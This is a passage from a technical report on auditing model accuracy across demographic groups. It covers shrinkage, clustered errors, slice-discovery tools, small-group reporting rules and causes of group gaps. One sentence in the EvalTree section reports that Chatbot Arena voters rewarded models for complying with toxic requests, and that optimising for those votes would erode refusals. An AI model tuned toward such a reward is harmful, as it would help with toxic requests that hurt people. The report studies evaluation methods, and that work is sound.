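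Cherian and Candès flag groups by applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to bootstrap p-values. They tested this on records of 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. They looked for groups defined by race, sex and age whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and allowed a false discovery rate of 10%. The procedure flagged nearly every group under 25. Earlier work had found a high false positive rate for African-American defendants, which Cherian and Candès traced mainly to the younger ones.

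These guarantees are approximate in small samples. In one simulation, simultaneous bounds meant to hold 90% of the time did so 84% of the time with 100 cases and 88% with 1,600. The auditor could certify only 15% of the groups that qualified with 100 cases, compared with 74% with 1,600.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Six patients say little about a model's accuracy for Hispanic women over 80. But the same test set has results for other women, other people over 80 and other Hispanic patients, and it would be wasteful to ignore them. *Shrinkage* combines a group's own result with a prediction based on the others:

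estimate = prediction + w × (measured result − prediction)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the group's result, and τ is how much true accuracies typically differ from their predictions. When the group is large, σ is small and w is near 1, so the estimate stays close to the measured result. As the group gets smaller, σ grows and w falls toward 0, so the estimate moves toward the prediction.

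Suppose the prediction for every group is the overall accuracy, 90%, and τ is 3 points. In one group, the model gets 19 of 25 cases right, or 76%. The standard error for 25 cases at 90% accuracy is 6 points, so w = 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2 and the estimate is 90 + 0.2 × (76 − 90) = 87.2%. If the 76% came from 400 cases, the standard error would be 1.5 points, w would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 78.8%.

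A better prediction uses what the group has in common with others. If the model is 90% accurate for younger men, 4 points worse for women and 3 points worse for people over 80, it should be about 83% accurate for women over 80. With the same τ, if the model answered 19 of 25 questions correctly for that group, the estimate would be 83 + 0.2 × (76 − 83) = 81.6%.

Evaluators can estimate τ from the data by subtracting sampling noise from the variance between groups as Lum and colleagues do. In the example of 50 identical groups, τ would be near zero and every estimate would move to about 90%, which is correct.

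### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues combine the prediction and the shrinkage in a single regression. They first calculate the ordinary result for each group. Variance estimates from a handful of cases are unreliable, so they pool the estimates across groups, assuming that every group has the same variance per case.

They then describe each group by a list of features. Some mark its sex, age band and ethnicity, some are averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits, and one is unique to the group. The regression finds a weight for each feature by minimising

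sum over groups of (predicted result − measured result)² / σ² + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

Dividing by σ² gives large groups more influence. The second term, a *lasso* penalty, pushes weights towards zero, so a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit enough. When λ is zero, the unique features let the regression reproduce every group's own result exactly. When λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose a λ in between by *cross-validation*. They fit the regression on nine tenths of the data, check it on the remaining tenth, and repeat until each tenth has been used once for checking.

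Researchers tested structured regression on 73,988 admissions of diabetes patients to American hospitals, using a simple model that predicted which patients would return within 30 days. They calculated the true result for each group from the full data, then drew 20 samples of 5,000 to see how well each method recovered it. Structured regression was much more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer. Its 95% intervals contained the true result about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than ordinary intervals.

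Two older shrinkage methods, James-Stein and empirical Bayes, gave estimates about as accurate as those from structured regression. The advantage of structured regression is mostly practical, since it comes with a procedure for confidence intervals and can include features such as earlier hospital visits.

The regression can also test whether groups differ at all. False positive rates and accuracy varied with sex, age and ethnicity after allowing for the patients' medical histories. The tests detected no such variation in false negative rates, but Herlihy and colleagues rightly attribute this to wide intervals and don't conclude that the rates are equal.

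### When pooling hides the outlier

Shrinkage lowers the average error of the estimates across all groups by assuming that the groups resemble one another. It can therefore hide a group that differs from the rest, which is often what an auditor is looking for.

Microsoft's results in *Gender Shades* show how much this matters. Its classifier's error rates were 0% for lighter-skinned men, 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 6.0% for darker-skinned men. Adding the differences for gender and skin type predicts 7.7% for darker-skinned women, but the measured rate was 20.8%. If τ were 3 points, shrinkage would lower that to about 15.5%, even with the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the study. With only 20 darker-skinned women and 4 errors, the estimate would have been about 9%, and the study's main finding would have nearly disappeared.

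Estimating τ from the data doesn't reliably prevent this, because one outlier among dozens of ordinary groups barely raises it. The good coverage in the diabetes experiment is an average over all groups, so it doesn't show that the interval for an unusual group can be trusted.

Pooled estimates suit a buyer who wants the best guess for every group, but auditors should also see each group's own result. A large difference between a group's own result and its pooled estimate is a reason to collect more cases from that group, since the data can't yet show whether the difference is due to chance or to a model failure specific to that group.

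### Repeated runs of language models

Language models add another source of noise, because the same model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this *prediction noise* and distinguishes it from *data noise*, which comes from having a limited number of questions. Repeated runs reduce only the first. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

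(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Running each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, so the confidence interval shrinks by at most 42%. A tester who asks 50 questions in Swahili 20 times each measures those questions more precisely but still has a sample of 50.

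Whether an interval should include data noise depends on the claim it supports. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which concerns only the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which concerns all similar questions. A model card that describes how well a model works in Swahili is making a claim about generalized accuracy, so it needs the wider interval, which includes data noise.

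They also fit statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question, which can narrow the intervals but requires extra assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two tasks on which the tested models averaged about 83%. The models were less consistent when they answered the same logic problem again, so more runs would help most on that task. Their results varied more from one question to another when the questions were about tables, so adding questions would help most there.

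### Clustered questions

All the formulas so far assume independent cases. Questions about the same passage, sentences from the same template and recordings of the same speaker are not independent, so each extra one adds less information. A common approximation is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

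Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when school mathematics problems are generated from shared templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With 10 variants of each of 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. Results on variants of the same template were correlated (ρ of about 0.74), so the design effect was about 7.7 and those 100 problems were equivalent to only about 13 independent ones. The ordinary 95% interval contained the right score 51% of the time.

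The interval for a template test like Jigsaw's therefore has to reflect the number of templates as well as the number of sentences.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for correlations within each cluster. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Testers can also bootstrap whole clusters. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) does this because each of its basic items appears in 27 combinations of languages. Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters. In Qiu's experiment with 10 templates, resampling whole templates raised the coverage to only 85%. Using ρ from an earlier test on other questions brought it close to 95%.

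Accounting for clustering can change conclusions about groups as well as confidence intervals. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed 4,282 recordings of 105 people, which had been used to compare speech recognisers on Black and white speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, race and gender seemed to interact, meaning that the errors for some groups differed from the sum of the two effects. After averaging the results for each speaker, they still found effects of race and gender, but no longer had good evidence of an interaction.

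Testers can also ask the same questions in two languages or dialects and analyse the difference on each one, so that variation in difficulty partly cancels out. Treating the two versions as separate samples of 1,200 questions gives Yang's three-point gap an interval of about ±2.4 points. Pairing them would reduce this to about ±1.7 if their scores had a correlation of 0.5. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, handles paired results, clusters and corrections for multiple tests.

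### What to print for a group too small to judge

Health statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out the rules for one US agency. It withholds a percentage in any of these cases:

- The sample or effective sample is smaller than 30.
- The 95% interval is at least 30 points wide.
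- The interval is between 5 and 30 points wide and more than 1.3 times as wide as the percentage itself is large.

A reviewer decides whether to print results of exactly 0% or 100%, and a footnote explains anything the agency withholds or flags.

The last rule matters for model cards because it is much stricter for error rates than for accuracies. If a model gets 27 of 30 cases right, the agency's method, which gives slightly wider intervals than Wilson's, produces an interval about 24 points wide. That width is acceptable for an accuracy of 90% but far too wide for an error rate of 10%. A group with that error rate needs about 100 cases to pass.

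The cut-offs are conventions but a reasonable starting point for developers. Leaving out a small group's row is worse, since readers may not notice that the group is missing, and small groups often have the most reason to worry. Merging them under "other" can hide a failure in one of them. The *Small Numbers Reporting Guidelines* from Oregon's Office of Health Analytics encourage combining related groups at an intermediate level where possible instead of withholding results.

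A better option for a model card is to keep the row, print the counts and the interval, and replace the percentage with a plain statement that there is too little evidence. An invented example:

| Group | Cases | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18 to 34 | 640 | 576 | 90.0% | 87.4% to 92.1% |
| Women over 80 | 12 | 9 | Too few cases to judge | 46.8% to 91.1% |
| Non-binary people | 0 | – | Not tested | – |

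The developer should leave the second group out of any worst-group score and say so. If the cases are clustered, the table should also give the number of speakers, passages or templates, as Miller recommends. A note should state whether the intervals apply to each row separately or to all rows together. For example, *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of language models on detecting money laundering, labels its intervals "cellwise" and makes no joint claim about which models beat the baseline. If counts as small as 12 could identify someone, the developer can print a range such as "fewer than 30" and omit the number of correct answers.

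## Searching for failures nobody named in advance

A model can fail on cases that nobody thought to list as a group. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains found such a failure by going through the model's mistakes one at a time. *Slice discovery* automates part of that work. A program searches the test data for *slices*, subsets of cases that have something in common and that the model handles worse than the rest.

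Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, state the problem formally. The inputs are a trained model and n test cases with correct labels. The output is a set of slicing functions, each of which takes a case and returns 1 if it belongs to the slice and 0 if it doesn't. The model underperforms on a slice if

accuracy inside the slice < accuracy outside it − ε

where the user chooses the margin ε. The slice also has to be *coherent*, meaning that its members share a concept an expert would recognise, such as "collapsed lungs without a chest drain". Without that requirement the problem would be trivial, because a program could return all of the model's errors as one slice with an accuracy of 0%.

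### Searching combinations of table columns

Coherent slices are easy to produce from a table because the columns are already named. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, which defines each slice by one or more column values, such as "sex = male and education = master's degree".

In their example, a model uses 30,000 census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They measure its errors by *log loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A perfect model has a log loss of 0, and one that always assigns a probability of 50% has a log loss of 0.69.

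| Slice | People | Log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Professional occupations | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The *effect size* expresses the gap between a slice and all the other cases in units of the typical spread of individual losses:

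effect size = √2 × (loss in slice − loss in rest) / √(variance in slice + variance in rest)

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The model has a higher log loss on professionals than on men, but the effect size is smaller for professionals. This is because Slice Finder compares each group with everyone outside it, and the model does unusually well on women, the comparison group for men.

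The number of possible slices grows very quickly. A table with 15 columns and ten values in each has 150 slices with one condition, 10,500 with two and 455,000 with three. Slice Finder therefore starts with the simplest slices and stops early where it can:

1. Divide numerical columns into ranges, and merge rare categories into "other values".
2. Calculate the effect size of every slice with one condition.
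3. Take the slices whose effect size reaches a threshold, largest slice first, and test whether each gap is statistically significant.
4. Report the slices that pass, and don't divide them any further.
5. Add one more condition to each of the remaining slices, skip any that fall inside a reported slice, and repeat until there are enough results.

With a threshold of 0.3, only the doctorate slice in the table would qualify. If that slice passed the significance test, Slice Finder would skip men with doctorates but go on to test men with master's degrees. This keeps the results short and readable. But if the model failed only on older people with doctorates, Slice Finder would still report everyone with a doctorate.

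Running this many tests will produce false alarms, and the usual corrections require the number of tests in advance, which isn't known when Slice Finder starts. Slice Finder uses *α-investing* instead. It starts with a set amount of permitted error, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries, divided by the expected number of all discoveries, below the chosen limit.

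Chung and colleagues tested Slice Finder's search by planting failures. They picked slices at random and flipped the correct labels of about half the cases in each. The search recovered these slices more accurately than a decision tree, which can't return overlapping slices, and much more accurately than clustering similar records.

SliceLine (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) also looks for slices in tables. *AutoSlicer* (2022) adds a minimum slice size, which saves a lot of work because if a slice is too small, so are all its subsets. But methods like these can only find failures that the table's columns describe, so they would have missed the chest drains, which nobody had recorded.

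### Clustering images by appearance and error

Photographs, X-rays and sound recordings rarely come with useful columns. For such data, most methods convert each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases, and then look for clusters with many errors. Domino does this in three steps.

Domino uses a model such as CLIP to embed images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a snowy street ends up close to the words "a snowy street".

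**Slice.** Domino then fits a *mixture model*, which assumes that every case comes from one of several hidden slices. Each slice has its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions. The fitting procedure adjusts all of these to maximise

sum over cases i of log [ sum over slices j of P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ ]

Here P(j) is slice j's share of the data, zᵢ is case i's embedding, yᵢ is its correct label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. If γ is 0, Domino groups cases only by appearance. As γ rises, cases with the same kind of error are more likely to end up in the same slice, even if they look less alike. Domino keeps the slices where predictions and labels differ most.

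To describe a slice in words, Domino averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. It then searches thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result. For a slice of birds photographed against the sky, subtracting the average bird embedding leaves something close to the embedding of "sky".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems with known answers, built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each problem, the model did badly on a chosen slice because the slice was rare, had many wrong labels or broke a pattern that the model could rely on elsewhere. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first to describe a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of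 slice.

Domino missed almost two thirds of the slices. On photographs where the model relied on a misleading pattern, a much simpler method that sorted cases by their cell in the confusion matrix did better. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security, and say developers should still run standard evaluations on accurately labelled, representative data.

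### Errors with the same cause

A model can misclassify two similar-looking pictures for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore define a coherent slice as one where the model is "wrong for the same reason". Their method, InfEmbed, clusters test cases for which the model's predictions depend on the training data in similar ways. It measures this dependence with *influence functions*, which estimate how much the loss on a test case would change if developers removed one training example and retrained the model.

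It can also trace a slice back to the training examples that did the most harm. On ImageNet, one slice combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. The most harmful training examples all contained clock hands, which the model apparently confuses with thin snakes. In a test on news stories, one slice contained 45 business stories that the model had classified as world news, perhaps because they named countries. The model's accuracy on another slice of 139 stories was 3%, but many of the "correct" labels looked wrong, so the test data may have been at fault.

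On the test problems from the Domino study, InfEmbed was more precise than Domino for eight of nine combinations of data and failure type. On SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted failures, compared with 85% for another method, PlaneSpot, but InfEmbed's false discovery rate was also higher, at 15% compared with 7%. InfEmbed also needs access to the model's training data and internal parameters, which outside auditors often lack.

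Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure coherence directly instead of hoping that clustering will produce it. They link each case to its nearest neighbours by embedding and count the links inside a slice. Their algorithm gives every case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

sum over i of wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × sum over i and j of wᵢ × wⱼ × qᵢⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small, and λ sets how much coherence counts relative to error. Because the formula needs only a loss for each case, it works for tasks other than classification. In driving scenes, it picked out pedestrians at night, for whom a detector scored 53.8 on average precision, compared with 71.4 for pedestrians overall.

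On a set of 886 benchmark problems, between 47% and 61% of the method's ten highest-ranked cases belonged to the planted slice, depending on the type of failure, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. The method's high coherence scores are less impressive, because it optimises the same measure that Yu and colleagues use to compare it with its rivals.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

These benchmarks test whether an algorithm can recover a slice that researchers already know. In practice, someone has to look at a set of images and work out what is wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) studies how well people do this.

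They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of the model's errors, making 60 sets in all. PlaneSpot also clusters cases by appearance and error, but it uses the tested model's own internal representation and its confidence in each prediction.

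The participants were 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, a participant looked at up to 20 pictures, described where the model seemed to underperform, and marked the pictures that fitted the description. This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

To check a hypothesis such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs by how well they matched the description, then went through the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that did match. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the hypotheses and dropped the rest from this analysis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. CLIP tends to pick clear, typical views, which are easier for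 the model. For broccoli, the model's accuracy was 88% on CLIP's picks and 58% on all the photographs. The researchers therefore used CLIP to choose the comparison sample too.

| Source of the pictures | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Pictures that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |

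Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Participants also found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than the random errors. Domino helped, but about a quarter of the hypotheses formed with it were still wrong. A developer who believed a wrong hypothesis might spend months collecting photographs that the model didn't need.

Coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. Across Domino and PlaneSpot, 61% of all hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those for which at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted the description. Earlier studies had often counted a slice as a success if people could easily describe it, so this result casts doubt on their evidence.

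People also interpret the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms, and for 30% all three descriptions differed.

The participants were students looking at familiar objects, and doctors looking at X-rays might do better. But the researchers checked the hypotheses on photographs from the same collection that the algorithms had searched. Some of these photographs may have come from the slices themselves, which would make the hypotheses look more accurate than they were.

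### How picking errors can make a sound group look bad

A group of 20 similar pictures with many errors can be misleading, because the algorithm chose them partly for the model's mistakes on them.

Suppose a model finds the giraffe in 90% of 1,000 photographs. Zebras also appear in 100 of them, and the model does just as well on those, finding 90 giraffes and missing 10. An algorithm that looks for clusters of errors could return 20 of the zebra photographs, including all 10 misses. Every picture in this slice fits the description "giraffes with zebras", and the model's accuracy on it is only 50%. Even a careful reader would wrongly conclude that zebras confuse the model, although its accuracy is 90% with or without them.

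Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because designers build the algorithms to return subsets with many errors. A slice can therefore represent a group's errors well but overstate how common they are in the group. Better clustering won't necessarily help, since a slice containing only zebra photographs can still include too many of the ones the model got wrong.

### Confirming a slice

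The remedy is to treat a slice as a hypothesis and test it like any other claim about a group:

1. **Define it in words.** The definition should be precise enough for two people to agree on which cases fit. "Stop signs far from the camera" is too vague, but "stop signs less than 30 pixels wide" would do.
2. **Gather all the matching cases,** including those the model got right. If there are too many, take a random sample.
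3. **Test on new data** that played no part in the search, because even a complete group can score badly by luck.
4. **Compare the result with the rest of the data,** and report the number of cases and a confidence interval.

In the giraffe example, step 2 alone would raise the measured accuracy from 50% to 90%. If the developer then collected 200 new photographs of giraffes with zebras and the model found the giraffe in 180 of them, the 95% interval for accuracy would be 85.1% to 93.4%, which rules out a serious problem with zebras. If accuracy stayed low instead, the developer could add "giraffes with zebras" to the model card as an ordinary group.

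Gathering the matching cases used to take the most work. A keyword search is easy but misses too many of them. In a set of hotel reviews, a search for "location" found only 5.9% of the reviews about a hotel's location, and a longer list of words and phrases found 65%. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that uses a language model instead. The user supplies a dataset and a criterion, such as "Muslim". SemSlicer turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question, has a strong model answer it for eight examples, and gives the question and the examples to a cheaper model, which labels every text in the dataset. The cheaper model can recognise comments about Muslims that never use the word "Muslim".

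The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 groups from four datasets that already had group labels. Its best fully automatic version had an average F1 score of 71.6%. The F1 score combines the share of selected texts that really match with the share of matching texts that the tool finds. When a person helped write the question, the average rose to 75.9%. Labelling 6,000 comments for one criterion cost about $1.70 automatically and $9.56 with human help, compared with an estimated $432 for paid annotators.

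SemSlicer's F1 score of 72% was high enough for finding weak groups. The existing labels showed that models did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 groups. SemSlicer's labels identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other, comments about gay people in a hate speech test. A classifier's accuracy on that group was 70.6% with the correct labels and 63.8% with SemSlicer's. Some of the tool's other apparent mistakes were probably mistakes by the human annotators. The researchers reviewed 40 comments that SemSlicer seemed to have selected wrongly and judged that 24 did belong in the group.

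In a small case study, a researcher asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher actually wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women, and a second run with that criterion worked much better. Refining a definition this way is sensible, but a developer who changes the definition after seeing a model's results needs new data for the final test.

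### Weakness profiles for language models

A benchmark for language models can test hundreds of skills, but its published categories are often too broad to show which skills a model lacks. Several newer methods therefore use language models to sort the questions by skill and describe where the tested model does badly.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, call such a description a *weakness profile*. They found that GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements right on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, but only 49.1% of those about using trigonometry to analyse shapes. EvalTree finds such differences by building a tree of skills:

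1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each question tests.
2. Another model converts the descriptions into embeddings.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into clusters, divides each cluster again, and continues down to single questions.
4. A language model names each cluster by summarising the skills below it.

The program then moves down from the top of the tree. At each cluster, it tests whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user sets. It reports a cluster only if the cluster and all its sufficiently large subclusters fall below the threshold. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, EvalTree will therefore continue past "algebra" and report "abstract algebra", whereas Slice Finder would stop at "algebra".

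EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of tests, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. They did check its results on questions kept out of the search, and accuracy on the weak skills was generally still below the threshold. They also simulated models with ten planted weaknesses, which EvalTree usually identified better than two earlier methods, TextDiff and QualEval. Finally, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on new questions aimed at its weaknesses. Its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as when they trained it on the same number of general mathematics questions.

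An apparent weakness can also come from the grading. In Chatbot Arena's votes, EvalTree found a cluster of requests about inclusive and ethical communication in which two much weaker models ranked above GPT-4. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Training GPT-4 to win more of these votes would have made it worse at refusing toxic requests.

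*Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to summarize in prose another model's strengths and weaknesses on one topic. Claude reads the tested model's answers a few at a time, drafts comments, and merges them into a card with about ten entries. On one card, it wrote that Llama 3 8B "struggles with combinatorial concepts", and Llama did give a wrong answer to a question about choosing playing cards.

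To check that the cards were specific, the researchers gave another language model the cards for two models and both models' answers to a three-question quiz, then asked it to match the answers to the cards. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. On seven school and college subjects, the language model succeeded 62% to 75% of the time. A simple rule that matched the better quiz score to the model with the better overall score did almost as well, at 61% to 72%. The cards' advantage was 3 points in high school mathematics and zero in biology, so the overall scores already contained most of the information that the cards gave for telling the models apart.

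In 230 ratings, 18 volunteers gave the cards an average of more than 4 out of 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity. However, they based each rating on one question, one answer and an excerpt from the card, which isn't enough to tell whether the card describes the model's other answers correctly. The entries also don't include the number of answers each judgement is based on. They are useful for deciding what to test, but a model card needs the numbers from those tests.

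More recent methods also generate new questions. *FailureScope* (2026) starts with 363 multi-turn conversation tasks that leading models find hard and sorts them into 11 skills, such as recovering from errors and keeping to a persona, with 26 to 38 tasks in each. If a model completed half of 38 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about ±16 points, so the original tasks can reveal only large differences between skills. *FailureScope* adds 1,098 new tasks of graded difficulty, aimed at 15 clusters of weaknesses, and 105 variants that test whether small changes cause a model to fail.

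*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one model to ask questions about images that another model will get wrong. Even the largest model tested, which had 8 billion parameters, still had difficulty recognising signs, logos and labels. Its failure rate on questions about software interfaces depended on the questioner, rising from 23.5% with a 3-billion-parameter questioner to 50.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. These rates measure how often one model can find questions that another gets wrong, so a developer shouldn't report them in a model card as the error rate that users can expect.

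## What a gap between groups does and does not show

A gap between two groups can be too large to be due to chance and still have several explanations. The model may be worse for one group, that group's cases may be harder, or the test data may be misleading. Developers need to know the cause before they try to fix the gap, since more training data won't correct wrong labels in the test data.

### Possible causes

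| Cause | How it produces a gap | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training data | The model has seen few cases from the group | Add cases from the group, retrain and test again |
| A harder task | The inputs reveal less about the right answer in that group | See whether experts, or a model trained only on that group, also do worse |
| A different base rate | The condition is more common in one group, which shifts the error rates | Compare samples with the same share of positive cases |
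| A confounding factor | The groups also differ in something else that affects performance | Compare cases that match on that factor |
| Wrong labels | The test counts right answers as errors, or errors as right answers | Relabel a sample from each group |
| A biased sample | The test cases are not typical of the group | Find out how each case got into the data |

Several of these can act at once, and some can hide a gap as easily as they create one.

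Adding training data directly tests whether a shortage caused the gap, but the result depends on which data is added. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive care records, recommends adding sources that correct the difference between the model's average prediction for a group and the group's true rate. If a model predicts an average risk of 10% for a group whose true rate is 15%, adding records with more positive cases from that group should help more than adding a random batch.

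Extra data may not help if the task itself is harder for one group. A disease can look different in different groups of patients, and *No Fair Lunch* (2023) points out that it may then be harder to predict in some groups than in others. The paper concludes that a performance gap alone is unlikely to be a meaningful measure of bias in such cases.

Confounding can even reverse a result. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) cites admission figures from the University of California, Berkeley, which suggested bias against women. When researchers looked at each department separately, they found that differences between departments had produced the pattern.

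### The time between two photographs

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 face recognition algorithms for NIST. On US police mugshots, the algorithms failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian and American Indian people than for white people, and least often for Black people.

Grother and colleagues warned that this result might have nothing to do with race. Faces change with age, so failures become more common as the time between two photographs grows, and that time may have differed between the groups. They planned to analyse this possibility later.

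An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an algorithm fails on 0.5% of pairs of photos taken less than five years apart and on 2% of older pairs, whatever the person's race. If 20% of the pairs in one group are older, its failure rate is 0.8%. If 60% of the pairs in another group are older, its rate is 1.4%. The second group seems much harder to recognise only because more of its pairs are older, and comparing only pairs taken less than five years apart would make the gap disappear.

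The pattern was different when the algorithms compared good portraits with photographs from border crossings. Failures were then often most common for people born in Africa. Grother and colleagues saw that dark-skinned travellers were often underexposed in the border photographs because of bright light behind them. They didn't measure brightness, so underexposure is a plausible but not established explanation for the failures. This explanation wouldn't help a traveller whom the gate rejects, but it does suggest that the border agency should fix the lighting before it replaces the algorithm.

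Differences in false matches between groups occur even with excellent portraits, so bad photographs can't explain most of them. NIST says these differences can arise when a group is under-represented in the training data.

### Wrong labels

An evaluation counts a prediction as an error whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is wrong. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) describes how medical labels can be wrong. If one group has less access to care, doctors test fewer of its members, and some people who are ill never get a diagnosis.

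Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in a group are ill, but doctors never test 40 of them and the records list those 40 as healthy. A perfect model would flag all 100, but measured against the records it would have a false positive rate of 4.3% (40 of 940). A model that had learned to miss the same 40 people would get a perfect score.

Sometimes the label measures the wrong thing. Barocas and colleagues cite a system for enrolling patients in extra care that gave different risk scores to Black and white patients who were about equally healthy. A test that used the same faulty labels could easily have missed this disparity.

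Wrong labels in the training data harm some models more than others. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. Performance fell significantly only where a model could easily tell from the image which group a patient belonged to. Otherwise, the model mostly learned the right pattern from the other group's correct labels.

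### Equal accuracy, unequal error rates

A gap can also appear when the labels are right and the model works as intended. Suppose a model gives every case a score of 0.2 or 0.8 and flags those above 0.5. Its scores are *calibrated*, meaning that they match the observed frequencies. In both groups, 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are positive, as are 20% of those scored 0.2. But half of group A scores 0.8, compared with a fifth of group B.

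| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.8 | 500 cases, 400 positive | 200 cases, 160 positive |
| Score of 0.2 | 500 cases, 100 positive | 800 cases, 160 positive |
| Base rate (share of positive cases) | 50% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 160/320 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 5.9% |

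The model misses half of the positive cases in group B but only a fifth of those in group A. Cases with the same score are equally likely to be positive in both groups, but far more of group B's cases score low. Of those low-scoring cases, 20% are positive, which amounts to as many positive cases as the model catches in group B.

The developer could equalise the false negative rates only by treating the same score differently in the two groups. To bring group B's false negative rate down to 20%, the developer would have to flag 60% of its low scorers at random, which would raise the group's false positive rate from 5.9% to 62%.

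The conflict is general. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that links the error rates to the base rate p:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

If a model has the same false discovery rate (FDR) in two groups but the share of cases that are actually positive (p) differs between them, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate (FNR), unless the model makes no false positives or correctly identifies no positive cases.

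Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result about the scores themselves, without a threshold. Let x be the average score of the positive cases in a group and y the average score of the negative ones. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group equals its base rate:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

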